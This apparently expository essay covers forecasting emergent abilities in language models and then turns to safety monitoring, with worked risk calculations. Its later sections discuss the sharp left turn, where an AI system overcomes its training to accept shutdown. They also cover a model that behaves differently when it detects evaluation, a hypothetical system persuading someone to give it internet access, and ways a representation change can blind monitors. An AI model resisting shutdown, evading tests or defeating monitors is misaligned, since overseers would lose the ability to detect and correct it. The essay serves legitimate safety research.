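Suppose a model needs only three skills and each training example uses one of them. The loss on an example is 2 until the model learns the skill it uses and 0 afterwards, and the model needs 600 examples of each skill to learn it.

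| Skill | Share of examples | Examples seen when the model learns it | Total loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| B | 30% | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| C | 10% | 6,000 | 0 |

The total loss falls in three steps, each later and smaller than the one before. With many thousands of skills, the steps would be too small to see. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $k$-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Once a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is

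$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the removable loss after $S$ training steps is proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Anyone who has measured the exponent on small models can extend this curve without knowing what the skills are. But to forecast when the model will learn skill C, they would have to know that C exists and how often the data require it.

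Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks' total loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly.

On real text, the Pythia models' loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That's plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can then explain a sharp drop by one quantum and gradual improvement by many.

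*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with published measurements and finds that it predicts well how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Real models therefore seem to learn rare skills sooner than their frequency alone would suggest. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for size and training steps. This fits published results better, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

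### Loss thresholds

A forecast of a model's loss would also forecast its abilities if models with the same loss had the same abilities. Du and colleagues tested that condition in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them twelve tests. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes followed the same curve.

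On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were a general exam and a set of mathematical word problems in each language. On these, models did about as well as guessing until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, the point at which they typically gave the correct next token a probability of 11 per cent.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to that mixture of text, that way of dividing it into tokens and that model design. Another developer would have to find a new threshold, and could do so only with a model that had already crossed it. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict all such abilities by extrapolating from models with a higher loss. A developer can use a threshold to predict when a planned model will acquire an ability that an earlier model of the same kind had, but not to foresee an ability that no model has shown yet.

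Researchers have since tried to explain the thresholds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a mechanistic account by Gu and colleagues (2025), and another by Huang and colleagues that attributes emergence to competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Such an explanation could eventually let researchers calculate a threshold in advance.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

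Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the threshold from models that had not yet reached it. They relied on the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task lets it beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss than it otherwise could. Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model that do no better than guessing.
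2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data for the task.
3. For each amount $D$, find the pretraining loss $E$ at which the fine-tuned copies begin to improve.
4. Fit a curve to these results and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve, which they call an emergence law, is

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted numbers. (In practice, the researchers fit the last two steps together.) Extending the curve gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

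They fitted the law to checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld more and more of the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On a general exam and on mathematical word problems, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to appear. On commonsense questions and judgements of grammar, it needed models that had used about half.

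Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. LLaMA 2 models, even with 70 billion weights, solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test. The law predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast loss was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion-weight model's, so an error of 0.1, which they would still count as a success, could mean misjudging the required size by more than a factor of two.

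A fourfold lead in computing is useful, but a developer's next model may use more than four times as much computing as its last. For abilities that small models already show to some degree, Snell and colleagues cite forecasts by OpenAI with a thousandfold lead. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability that was already there, so their method forecasts performance but not when a phase shift will happen. The method also needs training examples, so someone has to suspect a particular ability before they can forecast it.

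The reinforcement-learning test in *Probe with Participation Trophies* also trains a weak checkpoint to see what it might become, but doesn't forecast when an ability will appear.

### When induction heads will form

For induction heads, researchers can make a forecast without training any model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that their timing depends on batch size $B$, the number of texts in each training step, and context size $C$, the number of tokens in each text. The heads begin to form after this number of steps:

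$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens in each step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 128 texts of the same length, it gives about 1,300 steps, or 170 million tokens, so the larger batch takes fewer steps but more tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, trained on 500 to 2 million tokens per step. Such a wide range can produce a high correlation even when individual forecasts are inaccurate. Pythia trained on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts the change at about 820 million tokens. Howe saw it between 1.07 and 2.1 billion, so the prediction has the right scale but is somewhat early.

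Aoyama and colleagues also asked whether the heads would form at all. They trained 60 small models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, and varied two properties of its repetition. Frequency, $P_A$, is how often a token repeats one from earlier in the text. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often the next token then repeats as well. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

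$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

If half of all tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 20 per cent is enough for a model to acquire a new algorithm. If only 1 per cent are repeats, the reliability has to be nearly 90 per cent. This is a forecast of a phase shift from the data, since only models on one side of the boundary acquire the algorithm.

The effect of context length depends on the task. Under the formula, the heads form earlier when texts are longer. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite in a task where a model had to recall one item from a list, and *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) found that the time small models took to learn from context grew in direct proportion to its length. Aoyama and colleagues' explanation is that longer contexts make the right item harder to find but, in ordinary text, also provide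 more tokens and more repetition per step. A developer who applied the formula to a very different kind of data could get the direction of the effect wrong.

### From the structure of the data to a threshold

Some theories derive the point of change from the structure of the data rather than fitting a formula to past runs. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an artificial language with known rules. Once a model had learned the grammar and what fits in which context, its performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

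They compare this to percolation, the point at which random links join scattered points into one large cluster. In their version there are two sets of points, and links run only between the sets. One could picture objects in one set and properties in the other, with a link for each fact the model has learned. For large random networks of this kind, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ points, a standard result is that a giant cluster appears when the share of possible links present exceeds

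$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

With 100 objects and 400 properties, the threshold is 200 of the 40,000 possible links, or 1 in 200. With 1,600 properties, it is 400 of 160,000. Each new link joins small groups below the threshold, but just above it, a few more links can connect much of the network. A model could then infer many facts that were not in its training data.

This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which let Lubana and colleagues predict how the point of emergence would move when they changed the regularities in the data. The result is encouraging because the theory still worked under changed conditions. But the researchers had designed the language and knew all its rules. To apply the theory to ordinary text, someone would have to define the points and links.

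Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), predict which of two strategies a small transformer will use. A memorising strategy relies on the particular tasks in the training data, and a generalising one also works on new tasks. The memorising strategy nearly always has the lower training loss but is more complex. The theory weighs the two as singular learning theory does, and places the switch where both strategies are equally probable:

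$$\text{advantage in training loss} = \text{penalty for extra complexity}$$

The theory closely matched the behaviour of the trained networks. It can also explain the reverse of grokking, where a network generalises first, because that solution is simpler, and memorises later. Widening the MLP layers weakened the preference for simplicity and made memorising more likely. A larger model could therefore do worse on new tasks than a smaller one, and a forecaster who assumed steady improvement with size would miss this. However, researchers have to know both strategies in advance to use the theory.

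### When identical runs disagree

All these methods assume that a given training setup leads to one outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows that this can be false. In that study, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size, differing only in their random seed, on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had largely learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't.

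No model below a minimum size succeeded. Above that size, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs became common enough. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably report a sudden jump at that point, well above the size at which success first became possible.

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on news mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times for each condition.

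| Model size (weights) | Exam questions in the data | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most runs score near zero |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Some score near zero, others 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All score around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All score around 25% or more |

The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy. It did not appear in the models' overall training loss, which is the measure developers forecast best, so two runs could have equally good training loss and still differ in whether they could do the exam.

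In this experiment, models differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer in multiple-choice format, a fairly shallow ability. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on grammar is better evidence about phase shifts. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Six-layer models with the same design and training data learned different algorithms. Most applied the grammatical rule to every new sentence, and some applied the word-order rule to every one.

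Near a threshold, the correct forecast is therefore a probability. If a share $p$ of runs succeed with an average score of $s$, and the others score $f$, the expected score is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

A forecaster has to estimate both how likely a model is to succeed and how well successful models perform, because the two can move in different directions. In a counting task, wider models had lower average scores over part of the range because fewer of them succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

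A jump between two single models is therefore weak evidence that the larger size was needed, though the larger model may well have undergone a real phase shift. Suppose that 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 50 per cent at the next. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 35 per cent chance that the smaller fails and the larger succeeds, and a 15 per cent chance of the reverse. Even if half of all runs succeeded at each size, a jump would appear in a quarter of such comparisons.

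It's unclear how often this matters in full-scale pretraining. Replacing the top of a finished model is a much smaller change than starting again from random weights. Some transitions also vary little between runs. Aoyama and colleagues found similar timing for induction heads across three seeds in each of six setups, and most of the PolyPythias runs developed similarly. But a leading developer that trains its largest model only once can't tell whether an ability would vary much between runs. One successful forecast for that model would also be little evidence that the stated probability was right.

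### Whether recognition of tests follows a law

The best-known attempt to forecast a safety-relevant property from model size looks at whether models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues report that this property follows a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. For each layer, they computed a direction from 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. They then measured how well that direction separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds, and used the result from each model's best layer.

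The paper measured how far the AUROC lay from 0.5, and this distance tended to rise with model size. It claims that this trend makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but a model that recognises a test won't necessarily deceive anyone. The paper also states no exponent and makes no forecast for a model left out of the fit. The distance can't keep growing as a power law, because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

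Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that Qwen had seen some test questions in training. Manek (2026) included Qwen in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Two checks for memorisation gave no sign that the models had seen the study's prompts.

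| Family | Size (billions of weights) | Best AUROC | Position of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 |

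As model size increased, the AUROC moved up and down in Qwen and fell steadily in Gemma 2. Chaudhary and colleagues had used Gemma 3, so the Gemma results don't directly contradict theirs, but a law that holds only for some families is of little use for forecasting the next family. Larger models also weren't consistently more accurate when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test. The Gemma model with 2 billion weights was right 77 per cent of the time, and the one with 27 billion was right 51 per cent of the time.

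The best layer's move from the end of the network towards its start could look like a phase shift, but the probe may simply have been detecting which words the prompts contained. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may instead represent the difference more abstractly and make it available earlier. However, the best layer in the Qwen model with 14 billion weights was the first of 48, and Manek recorded the activations before each layer's attention step. At that point the model hasn't combined information from different words, so the probe could only have detected the words themselves. If a count of words can separate the prompts this well, the score is weak evidence of whether a model knows that it is being tested, and a curve fitted to such scores can't forecast that knowledge.

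### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) makes a more limited forecast of how often a harmful behaviour will appear once many people use a model. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send many millions. The method starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities in the test to the highest in a much larger set of requests.

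For an invented example, suppose that testing gives the first three rows of this table and that the pattern continues.

| Elicitation probability of at least | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 (extrapolated) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A developer who sent a thousand such requests once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Among a million requests from users, however, about one would produce the behaviour at least a tenth of the time.

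The developer first has to measure probabilities too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, so that they become common enough to count, and then corrects for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate such probabilities and proposes using the estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

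These forecasts depend on the test requests resembling what users will send. People trying to provoke the behaviour would make it more common than forecast. The method also extrapolates only from fewer requests to more requests with the same weights. After further training, the developer would have to measure the probabilities again, because the method does not predict how a phase shift would change them.

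## What predictability does to estimates of risk

An accurate forecast reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A developer could use Jones and colleagues' method to predict how often a model will help with dangerous requests after release, but would then have to delay the release or change the model to prevent harm. So the value of a forecast depends on what else has to go wrong before a phase shift does serious damage.

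### Four things that have to go wrong

The risk from a dangerous shift is roughly a product of four probabilities:

$$R = s \times b \times a \times h$$

- $s$ is the chance that training would produce a dangerous shift if nobody intervened.
- $b$ is the chance that nobody sees it coming and prevents it.
- $a$ is the chance that nobody notices it afterwards and corrects it in time.
- $h$ is the chance that it then causes harm that can't be undone.

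Each probability is conditional on the earlier things having gone wrong. A warning mainly affects $b$. As an invented example, suppose $s$ is 10 per cent, $a$ is 50 per cent and $h$ is 20 per cent.

| Share of dangerous shifts the monitor detects | Share of alarms the developer acts on | $b$ | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | All | 70% | 0.7% |
| 90% | Half | 55% | 0.55% |
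| 90% | All | 10% | 0.1% |

A good monitor whose alarms the developer often ignores is only slightly better than a poor one whose alarms it always follows.

The calculation understates the risk if early warnings and later tests share a blind spot. If a model starts to represent deception differently, both the probe meant to give early warning and the probe that checks the finished model may fail. If later tests miss 90 per cent of the shifts that escaped the good monitor, instead of 50 per cent, the overall risk is 0.18 per cent, nearly double the figure in the table.

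Developers can lower $s$ without knowing when a shift would happen. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a set of models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data. The models didn't acquire knowledge of these hazards, and it was hard to bring out by fine-tuning. The developers needed to know which text to remove, but not at which step the knowledge would have formed. Changing the training data can have side effects, however. In one experiment, adding a single person's details made a model memorise other people's details about 7.5 times as much.

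A forecast can also lower $a$ by helping researchers prepare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found a direction in its activations that reduced its awareness of being tested, and used it to test how the model would otherwise behave. A developer who expects a model to recognise tests can have such a method ready.

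A forecast affects $h$ least, because whether harm can be undone depends on what the model has access to and whether people can still shut it down. A warning gives developers time to restrict access, but it reduces the harm only if they do so.

### What silence from a monitor is worth

Most of the time, a monitor raises no alarm. How reassuring this is depends on the prior probability of a shift $p$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shift after silence is

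$$P(\text{shift} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take 1,000 imaginary training runs, of which 100 will undergo a dangerous shift. One monitor detects 90 per cent of these shifts and another detects 30 per cent. Both raise false alarms in 5 per cent of the other runs. (These numbers are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured them for dangerous shifts in large models.)

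| Result | Monitor that detects 90% | Monitor that detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, alarm | 90 runs | 30 runs |
| Shift, silence | 10 runs | 70 runs |
| No shift, false alarm | 45 runs | 45 runs |
| No shift, silence | 855 runs | 855 runs |
| Chance of a shift after an alarm | 67% | 40% |
| Chance of a shift after silence | 1.2% | 7.6% |

The risk estimate falls from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent when the better monitor raises no alarm, but barely changes when the weaker one raises none, even though both have the same false-alarm rate on safe runs.

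On average, a monitor does not lower the estimate of risk. The better monitor raises an alarm in 135 of the 1,000 runs and stays silent in the other 865, and averaging the estimate over all the runs gives the original 10 per cent. The actual risk falls only when the developer responds to alarms.

Researchers can measure a detection rate only for shifts they know how to produce, as Howe did with induction heads. Suppose that only half of dangerous shifts use the mechanism a monitor was built to detect. The monitor catches 90 per cent of those, but it goes off for only 5 per cent of the rest, the same as its false alarm rate. If it doesn't go off, the estimated probability of a dangerous shift falls from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. About nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from shifts with an unknown mechanism, so even perfect detection of the known one would only lower the estimate to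 5.3 per cent. Reading the same monitor more often wouldn't help much either.

The absence of warning signs is therefore reassuring only about mechanisms that researchers understand. A developer who sees no warning signs can be reassured that a model hasn't yet learned to copy repeated sequences, but not yet that its goals haven't changed, because nobody has a tested precursor for a change in goals.

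### How cautious to be after an alarm

The value of an alarm depends on how likely a shift was before the alarm. Someone who puts that probability at 1 per cent, the upper limit of Wheaton's estimate for deceptive alignment, should think an alarm from the better monitor has only about a 15 per cent chance of being right. People who start with different probabilities can therefore disagree about whether to stop training, even if they agree about the monitor's accuracy.

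They would also have to compare the costs of being wrong. If missing a dangerous shift is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, and pausing would prevent the harm, a pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of a shift exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+100} \approx 1\%$$

If the better monitor raises no alarm, the probability is still 1.2 per cent, so by this standard the developer should pause anyway. For a risk this serious, the absence of an alarm from a monitor with 90 per cent detection may not justify continuing.

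Barez and colleagues report a case where the consequences of missed cases and false alarms are easier to compare. Biderman and colleagues tried to predict whether a large model would memorise a particular text. They argued for catching as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A missed case means training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. Stopping a leading developer's largest run would cost far more, so the developer has a stronger incentive to set a threshold that is rarely crossed.

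### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument that early good behaviour should not reassure us is in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that the methods that had kept it aligned will fail at the same point. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

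He expects abilities to carry over to new situations because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. But good reasoning works for almost any goal, so nothing equally strong pushes a system towards the goal its developers want. Avoiding shutdown is also useful for almost any goal, which gives a capable system a reason to overcome its training to accept shutdown.

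Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the systems still reason well in new situations, but the training to accept shutdown stops working. His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people didn't adopt this as their goal once they could understand it, and they invented contraception.

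This would be a predictable change for the worse. Soares claims to know roughly what will fail, but not when. He also expects measures of alignment to improve beforehand and create a false sense of security. In Bayesian terms, he thinks good test results are about as likely whether or not the turn is coming, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Soares's position is consistent but hard to test. He thinks most of the advance evidence is already available, so he acknowledges that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems that pass certain levels of ability without a turn. But he doesn't specify those levels and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. If he listed them in advance, his prediction would be much more useful, because others could check whether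 newer models had reached them.

### Three claims inside one prediction

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into three claims. The first is that an AI system's abilities will extend to many fields it wasn't trained for. The second is that alignment methods that used to work will fail during this transition. The third is that people won't be able to prevent or fix it.

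Krakovna and colleagues treat suddenness as an optional part of the first claim, in which abilities spread through a phase transition, though it makes the threat worse. One possible cause of a sudden change is a bottleneck. Suppose a task requires five skills that succeed or fail independently, and the system performs four of them correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the fifth works only 5 per cent of the time, the system completes the task about 4 per cent of the time. If the fifth also reaches 95 per cent, the figure is 77 per cent. The researchers suggest situational awareness as a possible bottleneck, because a system that understands its own position could put its existing skills to better use. A forecaster who only tracked success on the whole task would get little warning of the jump, but one who tested each skill separately could see which was holding the system back.

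The third claim could come true in two ways. People might not notice the change, because it is too fast or nobody is looking, or they might notice but fail to find a solution in time. Better forecasts help directly with the first problem, but they help with the second only if the warning comes early enough and somebody has a method that would still work after the transition. If the second claim is right and old alignment methods fail, a warning may leave developers with little to do except stop.

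### Whether evolution is evidence

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and evolution passes on only a slight change in genes. Culture let humans pass some of what they learned to the next generation.

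By his rough calculation, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one, assuming two updates a second and a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers put most of their computing into the training itself, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment to the next system's design. This leaves no comparable unused capacity that a system could suddenly unlock.

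Pope also rejects evolution as an example of good behaviour failing in new conditions, because ancient and modern people each learned from birth in different surroundings. They are more like two separate training runs than one model before and after release.

This is a strong objection to using evolution to forecast AI progress, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth. Pope thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect their own training data. He expects such changes to be easier to handle because researchers can experiment with both processes beforehand. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through these changes. As evidence, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven technical advances, and expects no disastrous conflict between any of the methods and any of the advances. But human researchers made all of those advances,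 mostly to make training more efficient, so they are weaker evidence about a system that develops new concepts by itself.

Defenders of the sharp left turn have since made a case that depends less on evolution. Mathematicians locked in a room with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can think of ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those. An AI system that could do this in every field could keep changing its concepts and options without new data from its developers. The threat would then come from open-ended learning, and researchers couldn't settle whether the threat is real by studying systems that can't learn this way.

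Optimists reply that preferences can extend further than abilities. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose it, and a model can learn that preference from people who couldn't carry out the act. The reply is convincing as long as the model's concepts stay stable. If open-ended learning repeatedly changes its ontology, a preference defined in the old concepts could become ambiguous, as it did for de Blanc's agent. Optimists needn't assume that this happens overnight. If the transition took a couple of years, researchers who started early could measure whether a model's preferences survived each change.

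### A predictable bad change and an unpredictable neutral one

Jacob Steinhardt's *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) takes up the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that "more is different", meaning that a change in quantity can produce unexpected phenomena of a new kind. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt applies this to AI and expects future systems to gain abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers made the systems larger. His *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) proposes thought experiments as one way to anticipate such abilities and their consequences.

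Steinhardt assumes we can predict that there will be surprises, and perhaps work out some of them in advance. An unexpected ability could be useful, harmful or neither. Soares assumes more, because he also predicts whether the surprise will be useful or harmful. Pope assumes that a change will depend on mechanisms that developers can study in advance. Measuring how well researchers predict test scores wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is partly about how a change will affect a model's goals.

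Predictability and harm are separate properties of a change. Emergent misalignment is harmful, and researchers can increasingly predict it. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which features for character traits predicted whether a fine-tuned model would become broadly misaligned, and another in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the model would be afterwards. A developer who gets such a forecast can change the data or cancel the training, which makes the misalignment easier to avoid but no less harmful if it happens.

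In the reverse case, a model unexpectedly rearranges its representation of truth while its answers and goals stay the same. The change does no harm by itself, but it can disable the monitors that would detect a harmful one. Suppose it lowers the better monitor's detection rate from 90 per cent to 5, the same as its false-alarm rate. The absence of an alarm then provides no information, and the chance of a dangerous shift remains 10 per cent. The developer, unaware of the change, still estimates it at 1.2 per cent. Unpredictable neutral changes therefore raise the risk from later changes, and developers have good reason to recheck their monitors after each one.

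### When the turn comes

*It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger depends on what other abilities AI systems have by then. If alignment first fails in weak models, researchers can learn from the failure without much danger. If it first fails in systems already far better than people at research, those systems can help solve the problem while they are still aligned. The most dangerous time is near human level, when a failure could do great harm but researchers have neither that experience nor that help.

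A forecast of when alignment will fail would change what researchers should do now. If they expected failures well before AI systems had dangerous abilities, they could concentrate on tests and experiments. If they expected failures only after AI systems had become excellent researchers, they could plan to use those systems for alignment work. The post also suggests putting weak models in conditions that make alignment more likely to fail, so that researchers see the failure earlier.

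A commenter thought researchers could safely study even human-level systems in simulated worlds, as long as the systems didn't know about computers or laboratories. The post's author doubted that developers would limit a system's knowledge this way, and thought a system trained on most human writing might persuade someone to give it internet access.

Researchers have already produced misalignment in small models, which suggests that at least some failures come early enough to study. This is weaker evidence about a sharp left turn, because those models didn't suddenly become more capable when their behaviour changed.

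### Testing at intervals

Developers can't run every safety test at every training step. If they test at intervals, they assume that little of importance changes between tests. Phase shifts make that assumption risky, but developers can calculate how often they need to test if they know how early a warning sign appears.

Suppose a developer runs its tests each time the total computing used in training has grown by a factor $r$. A dangerous ability will appear at some unknown amount of computing, and the first detectable sign appears when the model has used $1/m$ of that amount. If the ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that at least one test comes between the sign and the danger is

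$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ln m}{\ln r}\right)$$

| First sign appears at | Tests at every doubling | Tests at every quadrupling |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the dangerous amount | 58% | 29% |
| Half | 100% | 50% |
| A quarter | 100% | 100% |

Snell and colleagues' forecasts needed models trained with at least a quarter of the computing at which an ability appeared, and about half for the harder abilities. Testing each time training computing quadrupled would always provide a test in time to forecast the easier abilities, but would do so only half the time for the harder ones. This optimistically assumes that the test detects the early sign whenever it is present.

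A test that comes in time may still come too late to act on. If training continues while researchers study the results, and the computing used grows by a further factor $g$, the safety margin has to satisfy

$$m \geq r \times g$$

If the developer tests each time the amount quadruples, and it doubles again during the analysis, the sign has to appear by an eighth of the dangerous amount. Pausing until the results are ready makes $g$ equal to 1, so the sign can appear as late as a quarter of that amount. A safety policy should therefore state how often the developer will test, how large a margin it requires and whether training continues during the analysis. If the policy sets a testing interval without estimating how early the warning signs appear, nobody can tell whether the interval is short enough.

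Developers can also widen the margin by looking for signs earlier. A little reinforcement learning on a copy of a checkpoint can bring out an ability that an ordinary test would miss, as it did with OLMo-2. Training and testing a copy takes more compute than testing the checkpoint, but it may save a developer from testing twice as often.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed after pretraining. Betley and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples, which add so little compute that they would be unlikely to trigger a new test on a schedule based on doublings of compute. A developer would have to test again after each stage of post-training, however short. Even then, people may connect the finished model to the internet or let it work for days, which puts it in situations that the laboratory tests may not have included.

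When developers respond to a failed test by changing the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint, Barez and colleagues recommend checking that the unwanted ability has gone and that it doesn't return as training continues. Filtering out data that looks harmful may not be enough to stop the ability from returning. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model picked up a hidden bias from another model's output even when that output was only number sequences.

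### Whether forecasts speed up development

Methods that forecast a dangerous ability can usually forecast a profitable one too. A developer that knows which data will produce an ability, and how much computing it will take, can waste less money on failed runs. Research into the causes of phase shifts has already found ways to make them happen earlier. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads form earlier by changing the attention keys, and Zucchet and colleagues got models to recall facts sooner by changing the order of the training data. Both groups were trying to explain how models learn, but a developer could use the same kind of knowledge to train more capable models sooner.

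Faster development can cancel out the benefit to safety. Suppose that better forecasts halve the risk of a disaster in each large training run from 1 per cent to 0.5, but also let developers carry out two runs a year instead of one. The yearly risk is then

$$1 - 0.995^2 \approx 0.998\%$$

which is almost exactly what it was before. Researchers would also have half as much time between runs to study the last model.

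This objection applies much more to forecasts of general abilities than to forecasts of harmful goals. A developer gains little commercially from knowing when a model will start to deceive its users, except that it can avoid selling such a model. Research on false alarms and on monitors that fail after a change of representation should also do little to speed up training. But any forecast can lead a developer to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. If the lack of an alarm leads it to start a run it would have postponed, the monitor has to be good enough to make up for the added danger.
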